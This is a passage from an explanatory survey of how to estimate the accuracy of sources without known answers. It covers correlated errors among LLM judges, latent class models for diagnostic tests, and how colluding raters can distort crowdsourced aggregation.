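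$$E[D_i] = f_i + \mu - 2\langle \beta_i, \bar\beta \rangle,$$

where *f* is the source's own expected error (its squared distance from the truth) and *μ* is the mean error of the population that the sources come from. The last term concerns bias. *β* lists how far the source tends to overshoot or undershoot on each item, *β̄* is the same list for the average source, and the angle brackets multiply the two lists item by item and average the results.

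If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the bias term vanishes. Every source's distance is then its own error plus the same constant, so the ranking is correct. The bias term distorts the ranking when sources tend to err in the same direction. Suppose people guess the height of a 100-metre building and their guesses centre on 90 metres. Someone who says 90 will look more accurate than someone who says 100, the correct height.

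Meir and colleagues show that, whatever the biases are, a source whose error is *γ* times the mean error *μ* has an expected distance between (1 − √*γ*)²*μ* and (1 + √*γ*)²*μ*. The upper limit for a source with average error is 4*μ*, which is also the lower limit for a source with nine times that error. So a source with more than nine times the mean error will always have a larger expected distance than a source with less than the mean error. They also prove that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

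This result needs no assumptions about the errors, but it is weak. On yes/no questions, a source's error is its share of wrong answers, which can't exceed 100%. When questions are hard enough that the mean error is above about 11%, no source can have nine times the mean, so the guarantee gives no information.

Much more follows if sources err independently and each has a fixed error rate. On yes/no questions, the expected distance is then

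$$E[D_i] = \mu + (1-2\mu) f_i,$$

which rises with the source's error as long as *μ* is below one half. The three advisers show what the simplicity costs in a small group. The 90% adviser disagrees with the others on 34% of questions on average, the 80% adviser on 35% and the 60% adviser on 43%. The order is right, but the two best advisers are almost indistinguishable, partly because the 90% adviser has worse company to be compared with. When the user turns these distances into accuracies in the way that Meir and colleagues recommend, the estimates are 76%, 74% and 61%, and the weighted vote is a plain majority vote again.

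In a large group, each source is compared with nearly the same set of other sources, so the problem shrinks. Meir and colleagues also offer a version that repeats the calculation, each time giving more weight to the distance from sources that did well in the previous round. They concede that a group of workers who submit similar answers can raise their own weights, which is a serious weakness when sources collude.

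### How well do the estimates match the truth?

To test any of these methods, researchers take data with known answers, hide the answers, and then compare the estimates with the truth. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell did this in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* with NELL, a program that learns facts from web pages. NELL used four classifiers to determine, for instance, whether "Monongahela" is a river, based on the spelling of the phrase and the adjectives, verbs and other words that appear with it. The data covered 15 categories, such as rivers, birds and drugs, with about 20,000 examples of each.

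Platanios and colleagues first took three of the classifiers and assumed that they erred independently. The resulting estimates of their error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is a substantial error in some categories, where every classifier's true error rate was below 10%, and a few of the estimates were impossible. Although NELL's designers had tried to make the classifiers err independently, pairs of them erred together about nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

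Their alternative method allows the classifiers' errors to be correlated. Four classifiers give 11 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more, but there are 15 unknowns: the four individual error rates and the 11 rates at which all members of a group err together. Many solutions fit, and the method picks the one in which errors are closest to independent. This reduced the average miss to 0.5 points and ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. With only 50 examples per category, the average miss was 0.8 points. Some of the improvement may come from using four classifiers instead of three.

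The method did less well with classifiers that used brain scans to tell which of two passages from a Harry Potter chapter a person was reading. Its estimates of the error rates were off by 4.4 points on average with eight classifiers, and by 11 points with four of them. The agreement rates alone give no reason to prefer the solution closest to independence, so success in one field is limited evidence that the method will work in another.

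Parisi and colleagues ran 33 machine-learning algorithms on 17 datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. When the algorithms' errors were roughly independent, it hardly mattered which label-free method combined their predictions. One sign of this independence was that a single pattern accounted for more than 80% of the table of covariances, which a user can check without any correct answers. That share was only about 51% in another group of datasets, where many algorithms were barely better than chance or even worse. There, the Dawid–Skene procedure sometimes gave poor answers when it started from the majority vote, and starting from the spectral meta-learner avoided this.

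Meir and colleagues compared the methods on smaller samples, with 15 questions at a time. They measured how much of the possible gain each method achieved, where 0% means doing no better than equal votes and 100% means doing as well as weights based on the sources' true errors. Here are some of their results for questions with two possible answers:

| Task | Workers | Average distance | Dawid–Skene | Spectral |
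|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated independent errors | 30 | 64% | 70% | 65% |
| Labelling images | 15 | 65% | 79% | 37% |
| Predicting events, version 1 | 30 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Predicting events, version 4 | 30 | 14% | 11% | 31% |
| Comparing images of dots | 30 | 2% | −6% | −3% |

Results varied more by task than by method. On the simulated data, where errors really were independent, every method achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible gain. When people predicted events, the methods missed most of the possible gain, and on the dots task two of them did slightly worse than equal votes. The repeated version of average distance achieved 71% of the possible gain on the simulated data, just ahead of the Dawid–Skene procedure, even though that data came from the model Dawid–Skene assumes. With only 15 questions, a more elaborate method has little data to work with.

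Data programming uses the same idea to produce training data for machine learning. The best-known system is Snorkel, from Stanford University. To build a spam filter, an expert writes short rules, such as "if the email mentions a prize, call it spam", instead of labelling thousands of emails by hand. Each rule is a source that may be wrong and may abstain on emails it doesn't cover. Snorkel estimates the rules' accuracies from how often they agree and disagree, then combines their votes into a probability that each email is spam. A classifier trained on these probabilities can learn to handle emails that no rule covers. The expert still has to watch for overlapping rules, since two rules that look for nearly the same words will agree whether or not they are right.

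### How people decide whom to trust

People also have to learn whom to believe when they rarely find out who was right. *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning* (Chuang, Zhu and Rogers, 2024) tests whether people use agreement among sources to do this. It builds on the hedge algorithm, a standard method for learning from several advisers. The algorithm starts by giving every adviser equal weight and lowers an adviser's weight each time that adviser is wrong, so it cannot learn when the right answer is not revealed.

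The "delusional" version still learns without labels, by estimating how wrong each adviser probably was. It penalizes an adviser in proportion to the total trust in those who disagreed with that adviser. If three equally trusted advisers split two to one, the dissenter gets a penalty of 2/3 and each of the other two gets 1/3. Trust then shifts towards advisers who agree with the majority or with someone already trusted.

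In the first experiment, 181 students imagined being stranded on an island with three other survivors. On each of 100 trials, a fruit was hidden in a box, and the survivors advised whether to eat it fresh or turn it into jam. The fruits varied along a scale from 0 to 300, and the right answer changed from fresh to jam at 150. One survivor put the change at 165, one at 107.5 and one at 50, so they were right about 95%, 86% and 67% of the time. Some students learned the right answer after every trial, some after a fraction of the trials and some never.

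Students who received any feedback, even on only a quarter of the trials, rated the 95% survivor the most accurate. Those who received none chose the 86% survivor. This survivor's dividing line lay between the other two survivors' lines, so at least one of them always agreed with this survivor, forming a majority. The delusional hedge also rated this survivor highest, while the ordinary hedge rated all three equally.

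A more sophisticated method would not have prevented the students' mistake. Even with unlimited trials, the covariance formula applied to the same three survivors gives the 86% survivor a balanced accuracy of 98% and the 95% survivor only 84%. It fails because the survivors' errors aren't independent. Whenever the 86% survivor was wrong, the 67% survivor was wrong too, and their shared errors looked like confirmation.

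The second experiment, with 77 students, tested whether trust spreads from one source to another. In the first five trials, the students learned the right answers. Only the survivor who had been most accurate in the first experiment gave them, and the other two were wrong every time. In the remaining 95 trials, nobody learned the right answer. For half of the students, one of the two discredited survivors now always agreed with the reliable one. These students came to rate that survivor as more accurate and trustworthy than the other discredited survivor, even though both had been wrong whenever the students learned the answer.

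## What happens when sources make the same mistakes?

Suppose the 80% and 60% advisers start reading the same newsletter and repeating its mistakes. Each is right as often as before, but both are now wrong on 12.5% of items instead of 8%. The 90% adviser doesn't read the newsletter and still errs independently of both.

The two readers now agree with each other on 65% of items instead of 56%, which raises their covariance from 0.12 to 0.30. The other two covariances stay at 0.48 and 0.16. For the 90% adviser, the formula from the previous section used to give 0.8. Now it gives

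$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.30}} \approx 0.51,$$

which corresponds to an accuracy of 75%. All three estimates are wrong:

| Adviser | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't read the newsletter | 90% | 75% |
| Reads it | 80% | 97% |
| Reads it | 60% | 66% |

The calculation counts the readers' shared mistakes as evidence that both are accurate, so it overestimates their accuracy. Their disagreements with the 90% adviser then look like that adviser's errors. As a result, the best adviser drops to second place even though its answers are the same.

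These estimates also produce the wrong weights. They give the 80% adviser odds of 38 to 1, while the odds of the other two multiply to only about 6 to 1, so the weighted vote always follows the 80% adviser. The user expects the vote to be right 97% of the time, but it is right only 80% of the time. A plain majority vote, which needs no accuracy estimates, would have been right 84% of the time.

Much less overlap can still produce the wrong ranking. If the two readers err together on just 9% of items, the two best advisers get equal estimates, and any further overlap puts the wrong one first. The user can't detect this from the reports, because three independent advisers who were right 75%, 97% and 66% of the time would produce exactly the same table. Asking more questions would therefore only make the user more confident in the wrong ranking.

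### The effective number of votes

Averaging several measurements cancels out chance errors, but less well when the errors go together. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish expresses the loss as a number of votes. If *k* sources have errors whose correlation averages *φ̄* over all pairs, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

independent sources, in the sense that an average over that many independent sources would vary by chance just as much. With no correlation, *k* sources are worth *k* votes, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. However large the panel grows, it can't be worth more than 1/*φ̄* votes. If the average correlation is 0.25, ten sources are worth about three votes and a million are worth fewer than four.

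In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

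To measure how much shared errors reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates whose errors were independent after accounting for some pairs being harder than others. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%). All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

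Shared errors also made unanimity weaker evidence of correctness. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity is still useful for deciding which answers to check first, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of pairs where at least one judge dissented.

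Extra judges added little, since a panel of five was worth only 1.96 independent votes on average. Dropping a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation between them, to 0.46, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

Kohli then tried better ways of combining the votes, on this task and three others. One was the Dawid–Skene procedure, which used only the votes. Another weighted the votes by each source's accuracy on items with known answers.

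| Task | Majority | Dawid–Skene | Accuracy weights | Best judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI answer | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

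Neither method made up more than 11% of the shortfall on any task. A third method, which chooses weights to cancel out the correlations, made up 21% on one task but did worse than a plain majority on another. Kohli's conclusion that the bottleneck is the correlated judges, and not the way of combining them, is a little too strong. On the second set of sentence pairs, following the best judge alone would have made up 46% of the shortfall, so much of the loss there came from giving weaker judges a vote. But nobody can identify the best judge without some correct answers.

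When judges depart from the human majority on a pair of sentences that people disagree about, they may just be reading the sentences differently. But this ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli's comparison with people is less secure. Panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but Kohli simulated them by drawing labels at random from the hundred given to each item, which would miss any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

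A panel can be accurate even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) check product details, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet no single judge did better than the panel, and an expert who audited 100 unanimous answers overturned none of them. Those answers had already passed another check, because the audit covered only answers that matched the label from the program that generated the data. Even so, when a task is easy enough, judges with correlated errors can be right nearly every time they all agree.

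The methods of the previous section can fail even when the formula gives a high number of votes. In the newsletter example, the two readers' errors have a correlation of 0.23, and the errors of the other pairs are uncorrelated. The three advisers count as 2.6 votes out of a possible three under the formula, but the estimates still rank the wrong one first. The result depends on which sources share errors as well as how much they share on average.

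### Which sources err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

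Two unrelated sources can share wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the reason they agree doesn't affect a vote count, since the wrong answer gets two votes either way.

On the larger leaderboard, models chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture. Models of similar size also shared more errors. These effects are unsurprising, but accurate models also had more errors in common than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because two models that correctly answer a question with a wrong key would count as sharing an error. If the pattern is real, replacing a panel's models with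 more accurate ones will reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing answers.

Kohli's judges fit the pattern in one respect, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, fewer votes than the original nine were worth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that LLM judges share training data and later training methods even when they have different brand names.

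How much does it help, then, to have a model checked by one from another family? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, answer this by splitting shared error into two parts. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims, and wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. If their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

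where *σ* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is the standard deviation of each model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues call the share that both accept false agreement. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The same arithmetic works for the newsletter readers, whose 12.5% consists of 8% from their error rates and 4.5% from the correlation. False agreement can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates. For models that accept 10% and 5% of false claims, it is 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% at worst.

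Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on five sets of claims. They took each model's verdicts both from its answers and from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

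The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, so a modest cut in correlation removed about one percentage point at best. A checker from another family can easily cancel that gain if it is less accurate. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs of models, so someone choosing a checker would learn far more from measuring the errors of the two models they plan to use than from knowing who made them.

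Using probes instead of the models' answers helped more, reducing false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers for this comparison so that both methods gave "yes" equally often. Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers.

### What contradictions reveal

Measuring *p*₁, *p*₂ and *ρ* requires correct answers. Without them, Gorbett and colleagues use the logical consistency proxy from the first section, extended to two models. They pair claims so that exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and the user knows this without knowing which claim is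 false.

The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims. False agreement, the share in which both accept the false claim, can't be lower than this. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false one. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%.

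In the other four cases, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. No contradiction check can find these cases because each model's answers are consistent with each other. If someone who can't compare numbers sees both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong, since the verdicts are the same either way. This is the flip from the second section, applied to a single pair of claims. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the floor is the best lower bound available. The best upper bound is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, which is nearly useless because it counts every correct agreement as a possible error.

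The floor's usefulness depended on how the models made their mistakes. Many models said "yes" too readily, so they often accepted both claims, and the floor caught 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this bias, it caught 30–78%. With probes that had learned from both claims in each pair, it caught as little as 5% on one dataset. Training a model to answer consistently can therefore lower the floor without removing the shared errors, so a floor near zero doesn't show that those errors are rare.

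The guarantee also requires exactly one claim in every pair to be true. This is easy to ensure with numbers, but someone writing opposites of more complicated claims may produce pairs in which both are true, and a model is then right to accept both.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to get a tighter upper limit on false agreement between two models by estimating each model's error rate with the Dawid–Skene procedure and taking the lower rate. On a set of film reviews, actual false agreement exceeded this estimated limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models. Like the covariance formula in the newsletter example, the procedure treats shared errors as signs of accuracy.

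### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical and veterinary researchers faced the same problem long before language models existed. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter, whose counting rule appears in the second section, published the two-test, two-population design also described there. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains that, besides the two conditions already given, the method requires the tests' errors to be independent.

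If *π* is the share of ill patients in a population, and the tests have sensitivities *ψ*₁ and *ψ*₂ and specificities *η*₁ and *η*₂, the share of patients who test positive twice is

$$\pi\,\psi_1\psi_2 + (1-\pi)(1-\eta_1)(1-\eta_2).$$

The first part counts ill patients whom both tests detect, and the second counts healthy patients for whom both raise a false alarm. Similar formulas give the counts for the other combinations of results. The researcher then looks for the values that best reproduce the observed counts in both populations. Statisticians call this a latent class model because each patient's class, ill or healthy, is latent (hidden). The Dawid–Skene procedure fits the same kind of model.

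Multiplying the sensitivities is valid only if the errors are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that in medicine. Severe cases are easier for every test to detect, so tests tend to miss the same mild cases. A different infection can cause false alarms on several tests at once. Two tests may also rely on the same mechanism, which is why *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, didn't treat its two antibody tests as independent.

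In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when researchers ignore such dependence. They simulated 500 patients, half of them infected, and five tests. Four were blood tests whose errors could be correlated. The fifth was a culture test, which tries to grow the bacterium from a sample, and its errors were independent of the others. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and analysed the results with several models.

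When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients and the model did not account for this, the estimates for the culture test were distorted most. As in the newsletter example, the model underrated the independent source because the others agreed with each other, so it underestimated the culture test's specificity. The 95% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, contained the true specificity in only 8% of the simulations. With a model that allowed for the dependence, the figure was 97%.

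However, the usual alternative when there is no gold standard, treating the best available test as perfect, was worse. In the simulation, culture missed 35% of infected patients, and treating it as perfect would turn a blood test's correct detection of any of these patients into a false positive. Even if all the tests were independent, this would make a blood test's specificity look like 76% instead of 90%. Across the simulations, treating culture as perfect lowered the blood tests' estimated specificity by 10 to 20 points, and the credible intervals never contained the true value. The independence model got these specificities about right, even though its assumption was false. Keddie and colleagues conclude that assuming the tests are independent is much better than assuming one of them is perfect.

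That conclusion comes from a setting where one source's errors really were independent, and the independence model can do much worse. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which shared errors among ill patients. The simulations covered 504 combinations of accuracy, sample size, disease frequency and correlation. The independence model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two correlated tests by about nine points, but the error reached 40 points in the worst few per cent of cases.

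The choice of model also changes estimates from real patients. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients with fever in Thailand. When they assumed the tests made independent errors, they estimated the specificity of one blood test at 87%. When they allowed the four blood tests to share errors among both infected and uninfected patients, the estimate fell to 76%. The second model also fitted the data better. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, compared with predictions of 49 from the independence model and 65 from the second model. Nobody knows the true specificity, though, and a better fit doesn't prove that the estimate is closer to it.

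### Finding the dependence

The obvious remedy is to find out which sources share errors and include this in the model. For two tests, that means adding a covariance term to the product *ψ*₁*ψ*₂. But even with four tests on one population, the model can include only six such terms, because there are 15 independent counts and already nine unknowns. Twelve terms are possible, since each of the six pairs of tests can share errors among the ill and among the healthy, so the researcher has to choose which to include.

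The newsletter example shows how hard it can be to choose from the reports alone. Suppose a fourth adviser joins, who is right 70% of the time and errs independently of everyone. The user can now run the check from the previous section, which compares products of covariances. Two of the products are 0.038 and the third is 0.096, so somebody must be sharing errors. But two explanations fit:

| | Who shares errors | 90% adviser | 80% adviser | 60% adviser | 70% adviser |
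|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | The 80% and 60% advisers | 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| The rival explanation | The 90% and 70% advisers | 75% | 97% | 66% | 63% |

Both explanations predict exactly the same reports, however many questions the user asks. With a fifth independent adviser, the user could tell them apart by assuming that only one pair shares errors, because the rival explanation would then need three such pairs.

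Okkaoglu and colleagues found the same confusion in their 2024 medical simulations. Researchers commonly fit the independence model first, then look for pairs of tests that agree more or less often than it predicts. In the simulations, the most common version of this check flagged the pair that shared errors only 12% of the time, and flagged the two tests that did not share errors 65% of the time. These false flags became more frequent with larger samples.

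The independence model adapts to the strongest agreement in the data. In one typical case, the correlated tests agreed on 87% of patients and every other pair on 82%. The model reproduced the 87% almost exactly by overestimating the accuracy of the two correlated tests, but this required underestimating the accuracy of the other two. It therefore predicted that the two uncorrelated tests would agree on only 79% of patients, so the mismatch appeared between them instead of between the correlated tests. The check worked as intended mainly when the uncorrelated tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones, but in those cases the independence model's estimates were nearly right anyway.

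Knowing how the sources work is a better guide. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) gave their models the correct list of dependent pairs. The errors were substantially smaller than with the independence model, but not always small. In simulations based on childhood tuberculosis, with 2,000 patients, even the correct model overestimated one test's sensitivity by seven points on average.

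They also tried a model that included every possible pair of tests, with priors that pull unneeded terms towards zero. This did almost as well as knowing the right pairs when tests shared errors only among ill patients. When five tests could share errors among both ill and healthy patients, the model had 31 unknowns for 31 counts. With 5,000 patients, the fitting procedure then reached a stable answer in only 43–59% of cases.

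Computer scientists have developed similar methods for larger panels. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, look for strongly dependent classifiers without using correct answers, then adjust both the accuracy estimates and the combined vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds terms for the dependence between LLM judges. More sources help, as the fifth adviser did, but only if enough of them are independent to serve as a comparison. Kohli's panel had no independent judges, since every pair had positively correlated errors.

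Another approach is to look for signs of dependence outside the answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected the responses of 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much smaller a file-compression program could make two models' responses when it compressed them together rather than separately, since texts that share patterns compress better together. After removing the effects of response length and the frequency of individual characters, they had a measure of how differently two models write.

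Models whose writing differed more were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their responses, but it had the same direction on every benchmark. When five-model panels were chosen for diversity on this measure, their majority votes gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable panels, and slightly more correct ones. Users can compute the measure without knowing the correct answers, so it is a reasonable way to choose a panel, but they can't use it to tell how many errors the chosen models still share.

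## What can be guaranteed when some sources are adversaries?

The newsletter readers share errors by accident, but adversaries choose their reports to do damage.

The simplest threat is random spam, such as the answers of a worker who wants to get paid without reading the questions. Such workers can be identified by their low rate of agreement with others. A cartel is harder to deal with because its members coordinate their reports on something other than the truth, so they can agree with one another as often as they like. One person can also act as the whole cartel by opening many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) mentions a market that emerged for buying high ratings for articles on the news site Digg.

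### How a cartel gains weight

Suppose ten raters answer yes/no questions, and both answers are equally common. The honest raters are right 80% of the time and err independently, so any two of them disagree on 32% of questions. A spammer who answers at random disagrees with every other rater on 50%. The average-distance method of Meir and colleagues gives more weight to sources whose answers are, on average, closer to the others', so it gives spammers little weight.

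If four spammers all copy the same random answers, they are still right only half the time and still disagree with the honest raters on 50% of questions, but they never disagree with each other. A spammer's average distance from the other nine raters falls to (3 × 0% + 6 × 50%)/9, or 33%. An honest rater's average distance is (5 × 32% + 4 × 50%)/9, or 40%, so the method gives the spammers the most weight. Repeating the calculation with the new weights widens the gap, because the spammers then count for more in every rater's average.

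The covariance method is also vulnerable, but in a different way. It attributes all the covariance between raters to the truth, and a cartel's target is another reason for reports to go together. Parisi and colleagues model a cartel whose members follow a target with independent slips, and prove that the covariance table then combines two patterns instead of one (in linear algebra, its rank rises from one to two). If the target has nothing to do with the truth, one pattern involves only the honest raters and the other only the cartel. With equally common answers, their strengths are

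$$\lambda_P = \sum_{\text{honest}} (2A_i-1)^2, \qquad \lambda_C = \sum_{\text{cartel}} (2\xi_j-1)^2,$$

where *A* is an honest rater's accuracy and *ξ* is the share of questions on which a member's answer matches the target.

The spectral meta-learner takes its weights from the stronger pattern alone. Given enough questions, it ignores the cartel completely if *λ*_P is larger and ignores the honest raters completely if *λ*_C is larger. Each 80% rater adds 0.36 to *λ*_P, while a member who never departs from the target adds 1 to *λ*_C. For the ten raters, this gives the following results:

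| | Two in the cartel | Four in the cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, honest rater | 36% | 40% |
| Average distance, cartel member | 44% | 33% |
| Strength of the honest pattern | 2.88 | 2.16 |
| Strength of the cartel's pattern | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Majority vote is right | 93% | 73% |
| Spectral vote is right | 97% | 50% |

With the two-member cartel, the spectral vote is as accurate as it would be without those members. With the larger cartel, it is no better than a coin toss, even though most raters are honest. The spectral vote is more vulnerable when honest raters are less accurate. If they are right only 60% of the time, 40 cartel members who always vote together outweigh 900 of them. A majority vote loses accuracy more gradually as the cartel grows.

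In Parisi and colleagues' simulations with 100 classifiers, the spectral vote was still nearly perfect when a fifth of the classifiers belonged to the cartel. All the methods failed once the cartel was large enough.

A user who finds two strong patterns in the table can't tell from it which one comes from honest sources, or even whether there is a cartel. In some of the real datasets that Parisi and colleagues studied, a second pattern accounted for 15% of the table on average, although the sources were ordinary machine-learning algorithms that nobody had corrupted.

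### When honest sources are in the majority

Real adversaries need not all follow a single target and make independent errors. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow them to answer in any way they like, including colluding perfectly on some tasks and behaving well on the rest. But at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* workers must be honest, meaning that each is right more than half the time, is equally accurate on every task and errs independently of everyone else. A group of 10 can then contain up to three adversaries, and a group of 1,000 up to 498.

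To see why this is enough, suppose that two explanations fit the same agreement rates, each with *n*/2 + 2 honest workers. The two honest groups must share at least four workers. Under both explanations, these shared workers are independent and better than chance, so their agreement with each other determines their accuracies, as it did for three advisers. Everyone else's accuracy follows from their agreement with these workers, so both explanations give every worker the same accuracy. If only half the workers are honest, the two groups needn't overlap, and Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case in which both explanations fit.

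The algorithm runs without information about which workers are honest. It takes three workers at a time, estimates every worker's accuracy as if those three were independent, and searches for a solution in which enough workers are independent and better than chance. In the paper's experiments with adversaries, it clearly outperformed earlier methods.

However, the guarantee is weak for small samples. The error in the agreement rates shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, and the bound on the error in a worker's estimated accuracy shrinks with the fourth root of that error, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many tasks. The conditions also fail when honest workers all struggle with the same hard tasks.

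### A few ratings of one's own

When honest raters may be in the minority, the ratings alone can't show which group to trust, as in the review site example. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore have the owner rate a few items too.

In their basic setting, a site has as many raters as items, and each item has a quality between 0 and 1. A share *α* of the raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the owner's judgement on average and that they err independently. The rest can behave in any way. The owner wants to find the best items, which make up a share *β* of the total. The procedure is:

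1. Ask each rater to rate about *k* items chosen at random.
2. Estimate which items each rater would put in the top share *β*, including items that the rater hasn't seen. On a large site, two raters will rarely have rated the same item, so comparing them in pairs doesn't work. The algorithm instead looks for a complete set of lists that fits the ratings and contains few distinct patterns. (It limits the table's nuclear norm, a number that tends to be small when a few patterns explain the whole table.)
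3. Once everybody else has finished, have the owner rate about *k*₀ random items. Score each rater's list by the owner's ratings of the items on it, and average the best-scoring lists, keeping as many as there are reliable raters.
4. Turn this average into a definite list by random selection, and draw again if the result does badly against the owner's ratings.

The second step works because reliable raters should have nearly the same list, and so form one large group. The owner then only has to use their own ratings to pick the right group from at most 1/*α* groups of that size. The owner rates last so that adversaries can't adapt to these ratings.

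Every list also has the same length, so a rater can't gain influence by giving more high ratings. If only a tenth of the items are good, honest raters give high ratings to only a tenth of what they see. Without the fixed length, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half would have more influence than any honest rater.

The theorem says that, with 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is within *ε* of the average for the true best items, provided that

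$$k \ge C_1\,\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4} \quad\text{and}\quad k_0 \ge C_2\,\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2},$$

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants.

Neither formula contains the number of items. If the numbers of items and raters both double, each item still receives about *k* ratings. A rater's few ratings only need to connect that rater to a group, which together covers every item. The owner's share of the work needn't grow either, just as an opinion poll's sample needn't grow with the population. If only the number of items grows, each rater has more work, since somebody has to look at each item.

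The number of ratings required is still very large. If half the raters are reliable and the owner wants the best half of the items with *ε* = 0.1, the formulas give 160,000 ratings per rater and about 740 by the owner, before multiplying by the constants. Halving the share of reliable raters makes the number per rater eight times as large. Steinhardt and colleagues think that fewer ratings per rater would probably be enough, but they show that the number required from the owner is close to the minimum. The result is best read as a proof that the problem can be solvable even when most raters are dishonest.

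The guarantee also applies only to the average quality of the list, not to each item. With *ε* = 0.05, a list of 100 items can have five worthless ones in place of five perfect ones and still meet the guarantee. A restaurant that has paid its reviewers needs only one of those places.

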